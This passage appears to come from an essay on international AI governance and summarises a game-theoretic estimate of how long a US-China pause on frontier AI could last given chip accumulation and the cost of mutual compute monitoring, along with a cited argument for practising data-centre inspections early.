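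Such an agreement becomes harder to keep as chips accumulate, because a country that cheats can overtake the other in less time. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader when the agreement starts, but less than six months after two years. The two countries therefore have to monitor each other more and more closely, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. If they also do matched safety research that each can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. Without that research, halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last 31.8 months instead of 18.9, and doubling it prevents any agreement.

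The exact number of months depends on the assumed costs and national interests. Plan A has the US and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, which would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's example, or limits on the chips themselves. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing soon, even if nobody has worked out how, and warns that they will adopt a flawed method if they don't have a tested one. Inspectors can start practising on today's data centres before a treaty depends on their work.
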